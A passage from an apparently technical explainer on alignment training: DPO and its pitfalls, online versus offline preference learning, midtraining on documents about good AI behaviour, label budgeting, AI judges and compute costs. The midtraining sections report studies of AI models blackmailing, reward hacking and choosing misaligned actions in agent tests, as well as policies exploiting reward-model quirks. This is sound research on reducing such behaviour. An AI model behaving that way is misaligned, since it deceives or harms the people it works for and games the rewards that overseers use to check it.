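Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

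Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF approaches it by trial and error. DPO takes advantage of the fact that the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same question, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

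where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward has dropped out. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and a labeller preferred the bleeding warning to "ibuprofen is fine". Before training, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance of this preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the warning three times as likely and the rejected reply a tenth as likely, the implied scores are $0.1 \times \ln 3 = 0.11$ and $0.1 \times \ln 0.1 = -0.23$. The gap of 0.34 gives a predicted chance of 58%, and the loss falls to 0.54.

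DPO removes the need to train a reward model, run a value model, and generate and score new answers. The developer still needs comparisons, and each update must process two answers. The developer also needs the frozen model's probabilities for those answers, but can compute them once in advance. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies DPO as offline reinforcement learning because the data are fixed and the policy does not explore.

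Training without online interaction is attractive for agents, whose attempts are long and expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this with DPO to train a research agent. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and an AI evaluator scores them. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four comparisons per task, or about 21,000 in total.

### How DPO can go wrong

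The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. In the warfarin example, the loss would also have fallen to 0.54 if the good warning had become half as likely and the bad reply a sixtieth as likely. The probability they lost may go to answers that no labeller has seen. Lambert calls this preference displacement.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the comparisons cover the answers that matter. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers, the third of which the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives. In the only comparison, the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives the first only 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO would not end at this policy, because its KL penalty applies to the policy's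 own answers and is infinite for an answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives.

Google DeepMind had a milder form of the problem with Gemini. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of rejected answers instead of raising the probability of good ones. A bounded version sometimes did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team decided it wasn't worth using.

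Noisy labels are another difficulty. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so a labeller's mistake can push the policy a long way. Lambert describes two remedies. Conservative DPO assumes a fixed share of the labels are wrong. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) softens the preference the policy has to fit, by aiming for a set gap between the answers and penalising the policy for overshooting it.

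### Why fresh answers help

Online DPO beat offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same pattern more widely, using four public sets of human preferences that covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both the online and offline arms used the IPO loss. The offline arm trained on the fixed pairs of responses, while the online arm sampled new pairs from the current policy and used a preference model, trained on the same human comparisons, to pick the preferred response in each pair.

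At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues used another preference model instead of people to determine the wins. In both arms, performance rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting policy. They matched the arms on KL divergence but not on computation, and online training uses more computation, so the study doesn't show which method gives more improvement per GPU-hour.

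Their tests ruled out some obvious explanations for the gap. Neither the wider range of answers covered in online training nor the quality of the offline answers explained it convincingly, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, but they wrote worse answers, so learning to judge a fixed set of pairs evidently improves writing only indirectly. Using pairs that resembled the starting policy's own answers reliably helped offline training.

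Even pairs like these go out of date as the policy changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta. The starting model wrote all the answers for the offline arm, so the data were on-policy at the first update and grew staler after that. Other arms generated new answers after every update or every few updates. The mathematics runs used a checkable reward. The chat runs used an existing reward model, and GPT-4o judged their answers for the scores below.

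| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics, but only a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval and a little under half on Arena-Hard. Generating new answers every 10 updates recovered most of the difference in mathematics and on AlpacaEval. Every 100 updates was still enough in mathematics, but made chat training unstable. Longer intervals save time because the developer can generate a large batch of answers in parallel.

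Training improved chat performance but also made replies longer, because the reward model tended to give longer replies higher scores. The researchers therefore had to adjust for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Online training on chat alone also lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

Theory suggests one reason why training on fixed pairs leads to worse results. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small example in which RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies and online DPO produces a better one. The likely reason is that a policy too simple to fit every comparison loses accuracy on some when it is trained to fit others. With fixed pairs, it loses accuracy on answers it might give now in order to fit answers it no longer gives. Online DPO avoids this by training on new pairs sampled from the current policy.

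Online DPO brings back sampling and a reward model, two of the main computational burdens of RLHF. It doesn't need PPO's value model, and it uses less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two answers per question instead of a whole group. Dropping the reward model as well seems to harm results more than the savings justify. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on choices from a simulated human labeller. Updating the policy directly on each new batch of choices did somewhat better than RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons, but was not competitive with a system that also kept updating a reward model. That reward model ranked 16 answers to each question, while the labeller compared only two.

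### Training on descriptions of good behaviour

The last option is to train the model with ordinary next-token prediction on documents, such as essays, news reports and stories, that describe how an AI should behave and why. Developers usually generate these documents with another model and can add them to pretraining or use them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The documents can determine what a model learns from an ambiguous demonstration. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One set attributed it to a belief in affordability, and the other to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political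 opinions.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was documents describing AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. One test used simple questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, many of them about the same scenarios as those documents. This model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the two rates less, to 31% and 22%.

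After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. Average scores on capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. The documents also worked when the researchers added them at the end of pretraining, in an extra billion tokens, half of them new documents. Each full run of 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so at that rate the extra billion would take roughly 40 GPU-hours, not counting writing the documents.

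Two groups found improvements on harder tests, where a model acts as an agent and can gain something by misbehaving. Li and colleagues combined 41 million tokens of documents with fine-tuning on simple conversations. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than with either the documents or the conversations alone. Adding the documents also meant that a given result took 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. But with enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone worked as well in one of the models. Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% using documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs.

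The method is hard to get right. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks without success, and its early attempts often damaged the model's capabilities. The models could name the intended traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of the team's safety tests, but fine-tuning on chat examples improved results on all of them.

### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

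The evidence conflicts on whether these gains last. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of a smaller Claude model on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions previously trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead throughout, and their alignment kept improving.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. The company trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training. The documents had a small effect on the model's answers to Tice and colleagues' own questions. But on realistic agent tasks, average alignment was about the same whether the model had been trained on documents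 about good AIs, bad AIs or neither. In chat tests, both kinds of document tended to help, so those about good AIs had no consistent advantage.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem more clearly with an invented task. The model assigns crews to trading voyages, and it can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. Midtraining documents taught it to follow the charter. The later training examples were ambiguous, because the fair crew was also the cheapest. In tests where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the documents raised the rate of fair choices by 34 percentage points in a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points in one trained with GRPO without written reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

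Supervised fine-tuning could also remove the effect. A larger model trained on 190 million tokens of documents chose fairly 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 8,192 ambiguous examples. When 164 of those examples favoured the cheapest crew, the figure dropped to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked. The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

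Training on documents seems least effective when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models trained on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, so that learning to cheat wouldn't make them misaligned in other ways. The models held this belief even under hostile questioning, but it didn't prevent the wider misalignment. Saying in the training prompts that hacking was acceptable did work, and left misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their documents to prevent reward hacking where the training tasks encourage it.

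Most of these results could be explained if documents influence which behaviour a model adopts when later training allows several, but a reward for different behaviour overrides that influence. This remains a guess, because the studies also used different documents and models. It suggests that developers should use documents to make good behaviour more likely at the start, but still check the rewards. Reinforcement learning can also have broad effects. In separate work from 2026, OpenAI mixed a small share of tasks rewarding beneficial traits into otherwise standard reinforcement learning, and found that alignment improved well beyond those tasks.

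The table compares the cost of each method with that of RLHF.

| Method | Data needed | Relative cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Prompts, and a judge or automatic check | Lower: one round of sampling and scoring, then ordinary fine-tuning | Cannot select behaviour the samples lack; ignores rejected answers |
| Offline DPO | Comparisons of existing answers | Much lower if the comparisons exist: no reward model and no new samples | Data go out of date; may raise the probability of answers nobody has judged |
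| Online or periodically refreshed DPO | Prompts, and a reward model or AI judge | Slightly lower: no value model, and long refresh intervals allow parallel sampling | Can be unstable; exploits faults in the reward model |
| Documents about intended values | A written account of the values, and a model to expand it into millions of tokens | Low: no human judgements, and a short extra stage of next-token training | A little contrary training can override it; uncertain survival through reinforcement learning |

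## Budgeting human judgements

Reinforcement learning produces attempts much faster than people can judge them. An agent learning an Atari video game may need thousands of hours of play. Watching 1,000 of those hours in real time would take one person 25 working weeks, and the next training run would need another 25. The same problem arises with language models. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question, which would yield 640,000 answers for 10,000 questions. Having people score them all at a dollar each would cost 640,000 dollars.

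### The first large saving

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to cut the number of judgements by several orders of magnitude, using the kind of learned evaluator that Christiano had proposed in "Efficient feedback". Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games without ever seeing the true reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

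1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. It scored each moment, added up the scores over a clip, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between two totals into a predicted preference.

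The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The system averaged their predictions. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, it drew ten times as many pairs as they would see and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. People took three to five seconds over each comparison, so 700 took about an hour or less. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games, but on several they fell short of agents trained on the true score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, which cut the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. The method also worked where nobody had a reward formula. After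 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated feedback. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was a crude method, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The system therefore kept requesting comparisons throughout training, but less and less often.

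Clip length also affected how much human time was needed. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about 25 dollars in computation, and that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. It concluded that cutting the number of labels further would save little. That no longer holds for language models, because reading two long answers takes much longer than five seconds. At Lambert's figure of a dollar per judgement, 5,000 comparisons would cost 5,000 dollars.

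### What one comparison is worth

People make mistakes, so a comparison carries less information than it seems to. The 72.6% agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's labellers gives a way to estimate how much. Suppose that every pair contains a better answer, and that each labeller picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

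$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.84.$$

Suppose also that either answer is equally likely to be the better one before anybody looks. Finding out for certain would then be worth one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A labeller who is right 84% of the time provides

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}.$$

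If three labellers judge the same pair, their majority is right 93% of the time, but their votes carry 0.70 bits in total, compared with 1.07 bits for three votes on three different pairs. For training a reward model, it is therefore usually better to spend the budget on new pairs than on second opinions. Better agreement is also worth paying for. A second group of InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, which by the same calculation gives 0.44 bits per comparison, nearly a quarter more than the first group's.

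The pairwise comparisons from a ranking carry less information than the same number of independent judgements. Four answers can be put in only 24 orders, so the six comparisons from ranking them carry at most 4.6 bits. For nine answers, the limit is 18.5 bits from 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same update.

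The figure of 0.36 bits assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and equally often on every pair. If they share a weakness for confident answers, they will agree on wrong choices, and $p$ will be lower than 0.84. Mistakes are also unlikely to be equally common on every pair. In the extreme case, labellers might agree perfectly on clear pairs and guess on the rest. An agreement rate of 72.6% would then mean that 45% of pairs were clear and provided one bit each, while the rest provided none. The average would be 0.45 bits per pair, but a developer who could recognise the clear pairs in advance, and had only those labelled, would get more than twice as much information for the same money.

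Even when people find the choice between a pair clear, their judgement adds no information if the reward model can already predict it. The best pairs to pay for are those on which people would agree but the reward model's prediction is uncertain.

### A tenfold saving with simulated labellers

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that looks for pairs on which the reward model is unsure. Some of the same researchers had earlier used uncertainty to choose queries for a reward model, in Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, but had left the language model itself unchanged. The new system trains both as the labels arrive. It works through prompts in batches of 64:

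1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The system picks two of the 16, and the labeller chooses between them.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores, using these prompts and another 64 that nobody labels.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, each pair making its own prediction. This added well under 5% to the model's size. One network in each pair keeps its random starting values, which helps the predictions stay different where there is little data. The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 pairs, and the system selects for feedback the pair of answers on which the 100 predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule picked the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was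 "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

The policy's update for an answer $y$, compared with another answer $y'$, is

$$\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

together with a KL penalty that holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent versions. $P$ is the reward model's estimate that $y$ would win. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ is what the researchers call an affirmative nudge. If $y$ has an 80% chance of winning, then without the nudge it gets a weight of +0.3, and $y'$ gets −0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, chosen here for illustration, the weights are +0.35 and −0.25.

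Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced a weaker policy. The collapse may have happened because the weights without the nudge depend only on which answer is better, so the update, like DPO's, can make both answers less likely. The nudge slightly raises the probability of both.

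The system used fewer than 20,000 human choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At a dollar per choice, that would cut the cost from $200,000 to less than $20,000.

The claim of a 1,000-fold gain is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve of the form $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants. They extended the curves and expect a million labels to give the win rate that the offline method would reach with a billion. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as its largest run used. It also requires the gain to grow about 100-fold, from ten to a thousand, while the number of labels grows 50-fold. Small errors in the fitted constants would change the projection greatly, and it assumes that more preference data keeps helping.

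The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated labeller instead of people. The labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same model evaluated the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have appeared to improve. Its choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the learning system assumed, whereas real labellers do not share a single hidden score. In the experiment's favour, the simulated labeller was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so its preferences were not simple for the policy to learn. Larger policies might gain more or less.

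The baseline was also weak, because offline RLHF collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, although other experiments had already shown that fresh answers work better. Collecting new answers every 25,600 labels and retraining also beat offline RLHF, as did updating continuously but asking about random pairs. The tenfold figure therefore combines the benefit of frequent updates with the benefit of choosing pairs well.

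Real labellers would also have to work quickly. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take 312 rounds, which would last six years with the weekly deliveries Lambert describes. A developer would need labellers on call who could return each batch within minutes, or would have to accept larger batches and probably a smaller gain.

### Whether choosing the queries pays

Other experiments have given conflicting results on how much careful selection adds once the answers are fresh. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models in place of human labellers. The selection rule favoured prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. It did not consistently improve win rate,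 and it made each cycle of labelling and updating about 20 times slower.

Active selection did help prevent collapse in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In harmlessness training with random pairs, this model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general ability tests, with large differences between runs, but it lost almost nothing with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current policy's answers are already informative.

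Choosing which pairs to label helps more when the candidate answers vary widely in quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) took answers from 30 models and used an AI judge to label the chosen pairs. The table shows how much each way of choosing pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO and a reward model trained on the same data.

| How the system chose pairs | Policy (average of four tests) | Reward model |
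|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (sampled) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (optimistic estimate) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For training the policy, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps did better than 60,000 random ones. The most uncertain pairs did worse than random ones, probably because DPO learns more from a clear contrast than from two answers of similar quality. The last rule used no judgements and always labelled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. These pairs trained a good policy but a poor reward model. The number of pairs could generally be cut less for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the results of the full dataset.

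The best pair of answers for training a reward model may be a bad one for training a policy. Asghari and colleagues' system allows for this by sending uncertain pairs to the labeller while also training the policy on the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest.

Another way to use fewer human judgements is to ask the labeller about only some prompts. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) have an ensemble of reward models vote for the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If the vote is split, the labeller compares two of the answers. Otherwise the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the labeller's, never on the ensemble's. The system also discards pairs that seem to have no clear winner. With the same number of queries, up to 30,000, policies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did much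 better than with online DPO and slightly better than with an earlier active method. Here too, a reward model replaced the human labeller and evaluated the results.

Selection can look more effective than this in simulations of simpler problems. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) ranked 100 items with fixed hidden scores. When they chose the pairs whose outcomes were hardest to predict, they needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to reach an accuracy that required more than 17,500 with random pairs. A reward model's problem is harder because it has to score answers it has never seen, and the policy keeps producing new ones.

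Theory gives some support to the simple approach. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with a KL penalty, a system can learn efficiently by sampling from its current best policy, without a bonus for exploring uncertain answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each answer's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its starting value, so the policy keeps sampling the alternatives. But with $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, and it also multiplies the bound on the loss. The proof shows that the total loss grows slowly as labels accumulate, but not that a small budget is enough.

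*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the expected loss from choosing the wrong best answer falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires the best answer to lead all others by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for open-ended questions like the warfarin patient's, where many wordings are equally good.

Random pairs from the current policy are a sensible default for most developers. Choosing pairs deliberately is worth trying when each label is expensive, or when the candidate answers come from many different models. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, since some people are more reliable than others.

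### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge can make more than 100 judgements for the price of one human judgement, by Lambert's figures. The gap is wider for specialists, since *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to 500 dollars an hour for oncologists. Whether AI judgements are good enough depends on the question. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, but adds that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge matched human labels 92.67% of the time, but it could see a reference answer, which makes the task close to a checkable reward. A judge can more easily confirm that a reply about warfarin mentions bleeding than decide whether its tone would reassure or frighten the patient.

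A developer can test a judge before relying on it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses items labelled by at least three people. The test replaces one person's label with the judge's and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if the test shows, with statistical confidence, that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. With three human labels per item, they would cost $300 at a dollar a label.

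Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and with each judge's best prompt they passed in 95. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (InstructGPT's labellers would score about 0.45 if both answers in a pair were equally likely to win.) The task made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33 on a dataset of text preferences, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.06 on a dataset about persuasion, where no judge passed.

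The test is least useful where people hardly agree with each other. When human agreement is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, the kind of data that RLHF uses, were below that level. A developer may therefore need to give labellers clearer instructions before considering whether to replace them.

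A judge can also agree with people on most items but have a consistent bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The comparison with people used only 30 pairs, but reinforcement learning would amplify such a bias because the policy can increase its reward by adding formatting.

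The best judges can also be expensive. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of whether models stay faithful to the data they are given, found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the researchers' own labels but cost too much to use at full scale, so they chose Kimi, a cheaper model. They had adjusted the judge's prompt using another model, DeepSeek, whose agreement score fell from 0.555 on the examples used for that adjustment to 0.350 on new ones, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. Developers should therefore reserve some human labels only for the final check.

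People and AI judges can also share the work of rating answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that high agreement between the two does not by itself justify replacing people, and treats the judge's ratings as cheap extra evidence about what human experts would say. In the simplest version, the judge rates every answer, people rate a random sample, and the developer uses the sample to correct the judge's average. When AI ratings are plentiful, this reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. The reduction is 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

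*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports that a related method, which uses AI labels to decide which records experts should read, needed 25% to 28% fewer expert labels than random selection for the same precision. Both methods are used to evaluate a policy rather than to train it. Their savings are much smaller than the price difference between human and AI labels because they still use human labels as the standard.

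## Budgeting the computation for a training run

Replacing people with AI judges shifts part of the cost from labelling to computation. A developer can make a first estimate of that computation from the model's size and the number of tokens it will process.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model with $N$ parameters uses each of them in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which processes or generates text, takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, bringing the total to about $6N$ per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those. These estimates omit the part of the computation that grows with text length, so they are too low for very long answers.

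Take a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 prompts like the warfarin question, and answers of 500 tokens. (Both methods also have to read the prompts, which this count ignores.) One pass of supervised fine-tuning covers 5 million answer tokens and costs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^6) = 2.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}.$$

In reinforcement learning with 16 answers per prompt, the policy writes 80 million tokens. Suppose the reward model is as large as the policy, and a frozen reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Each token then costs

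$$\underbrace{2N}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{2N}_{\text{reward model}} + \underbrace{2N}_{\text{reference model}} + \underbrace{6N}_{\text{training step}} = 12N,$$

and the total is $7.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or 32 times as much. A factor of 16 comes from the number of answers, and a factor of 2 from the extra passes. The same arithmetic gives a cost for the cheaper methods that can replace reinforcement learning:

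| Method, on the same 10,000 prompts | Cost relative to one supervised pass |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO on existing comparisons | 2.7 |
| Best of 16 answers, then fine-tuning on the winner | 12 |
| Online DPO on the best and worst of 16 answers | 13 |
| GRPO with 16 answers, a checkable reward and no KL penalty | 21 |
| GRPO with 16 answers, a reward model and a KL penalty | 32 |
| The same with 64 answers | 128 |

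Fine-tuning on the best answer takes much less compute than GRPO because the compute-intensive training step covers one answer instead of 16. Using a checkable reward removes the reward model's pass, and dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model's pass. Each change saves a sixth of GRPO's total compute.

Two other assumptions can change the ratio even more. Supervised fine-tuning often makes several passes through its data, and with 16 passes, as for InstructGPT, the ratio would fall from 32 to 2. Reinforcement learning may also teach the policy to write much longer answers than the demonstrations, and at 5,000 tokens per answer, the ratio would rise to 320. The count also doesn't measure how much the model learns from each attempt.

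### Why alignment once looked cheap

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation for InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two alignment stages together used 1.8% as much computation as pretraining.

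Reinforcement learning used 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but two of the developers' choices skew the comparison. The reward and value models had only 6 billion parameters each, so scoring answers took little compute compared with generating them. On the other hand, the developers mixed in eight pretraining examples for every episode to keep the policy from losing old abilities. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, these examples would account for about 50 of the run's 60 petaflop/s-days, and the rest of the run would have used only about twice as much compute as supervised fine-tuning.

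Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of alignment modest relative to pretraining, and found that alignment helped users more than a 100-fold increase in model size did. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

That amount of computation depended on short answers and a short run. InstructGPT's answers could be at most 1,000 tokens long, and its reinforcement learning used about 256,000 episodes in total. Reasoning models and agents now write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the example wrote 20,000-token answers for a checkable reward, one pass over the 10,000 prompts would take 2.4 petaflop/s-days. That is half of what supervised fine-tuning took for InstructGPT, a model 22 times larger. Developers also train for many more episodes, and reinforcement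 learning has grown from a negligible share of the computation in frontier training to a major one.

### Why generation takes longer than the count suggests

Generation is one-sixth of the arithmetic in the example with a reward model, but it takes most of the training time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Chinese company Meituan's training system, puts generation at 50% to 80% of the time in each training step.

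One reason is that a model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the whole model from memory for each token. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which an Nvidia H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. The reward model avoids this problem because it reads an answer that is already written, so it can process all 500 tokens at once.

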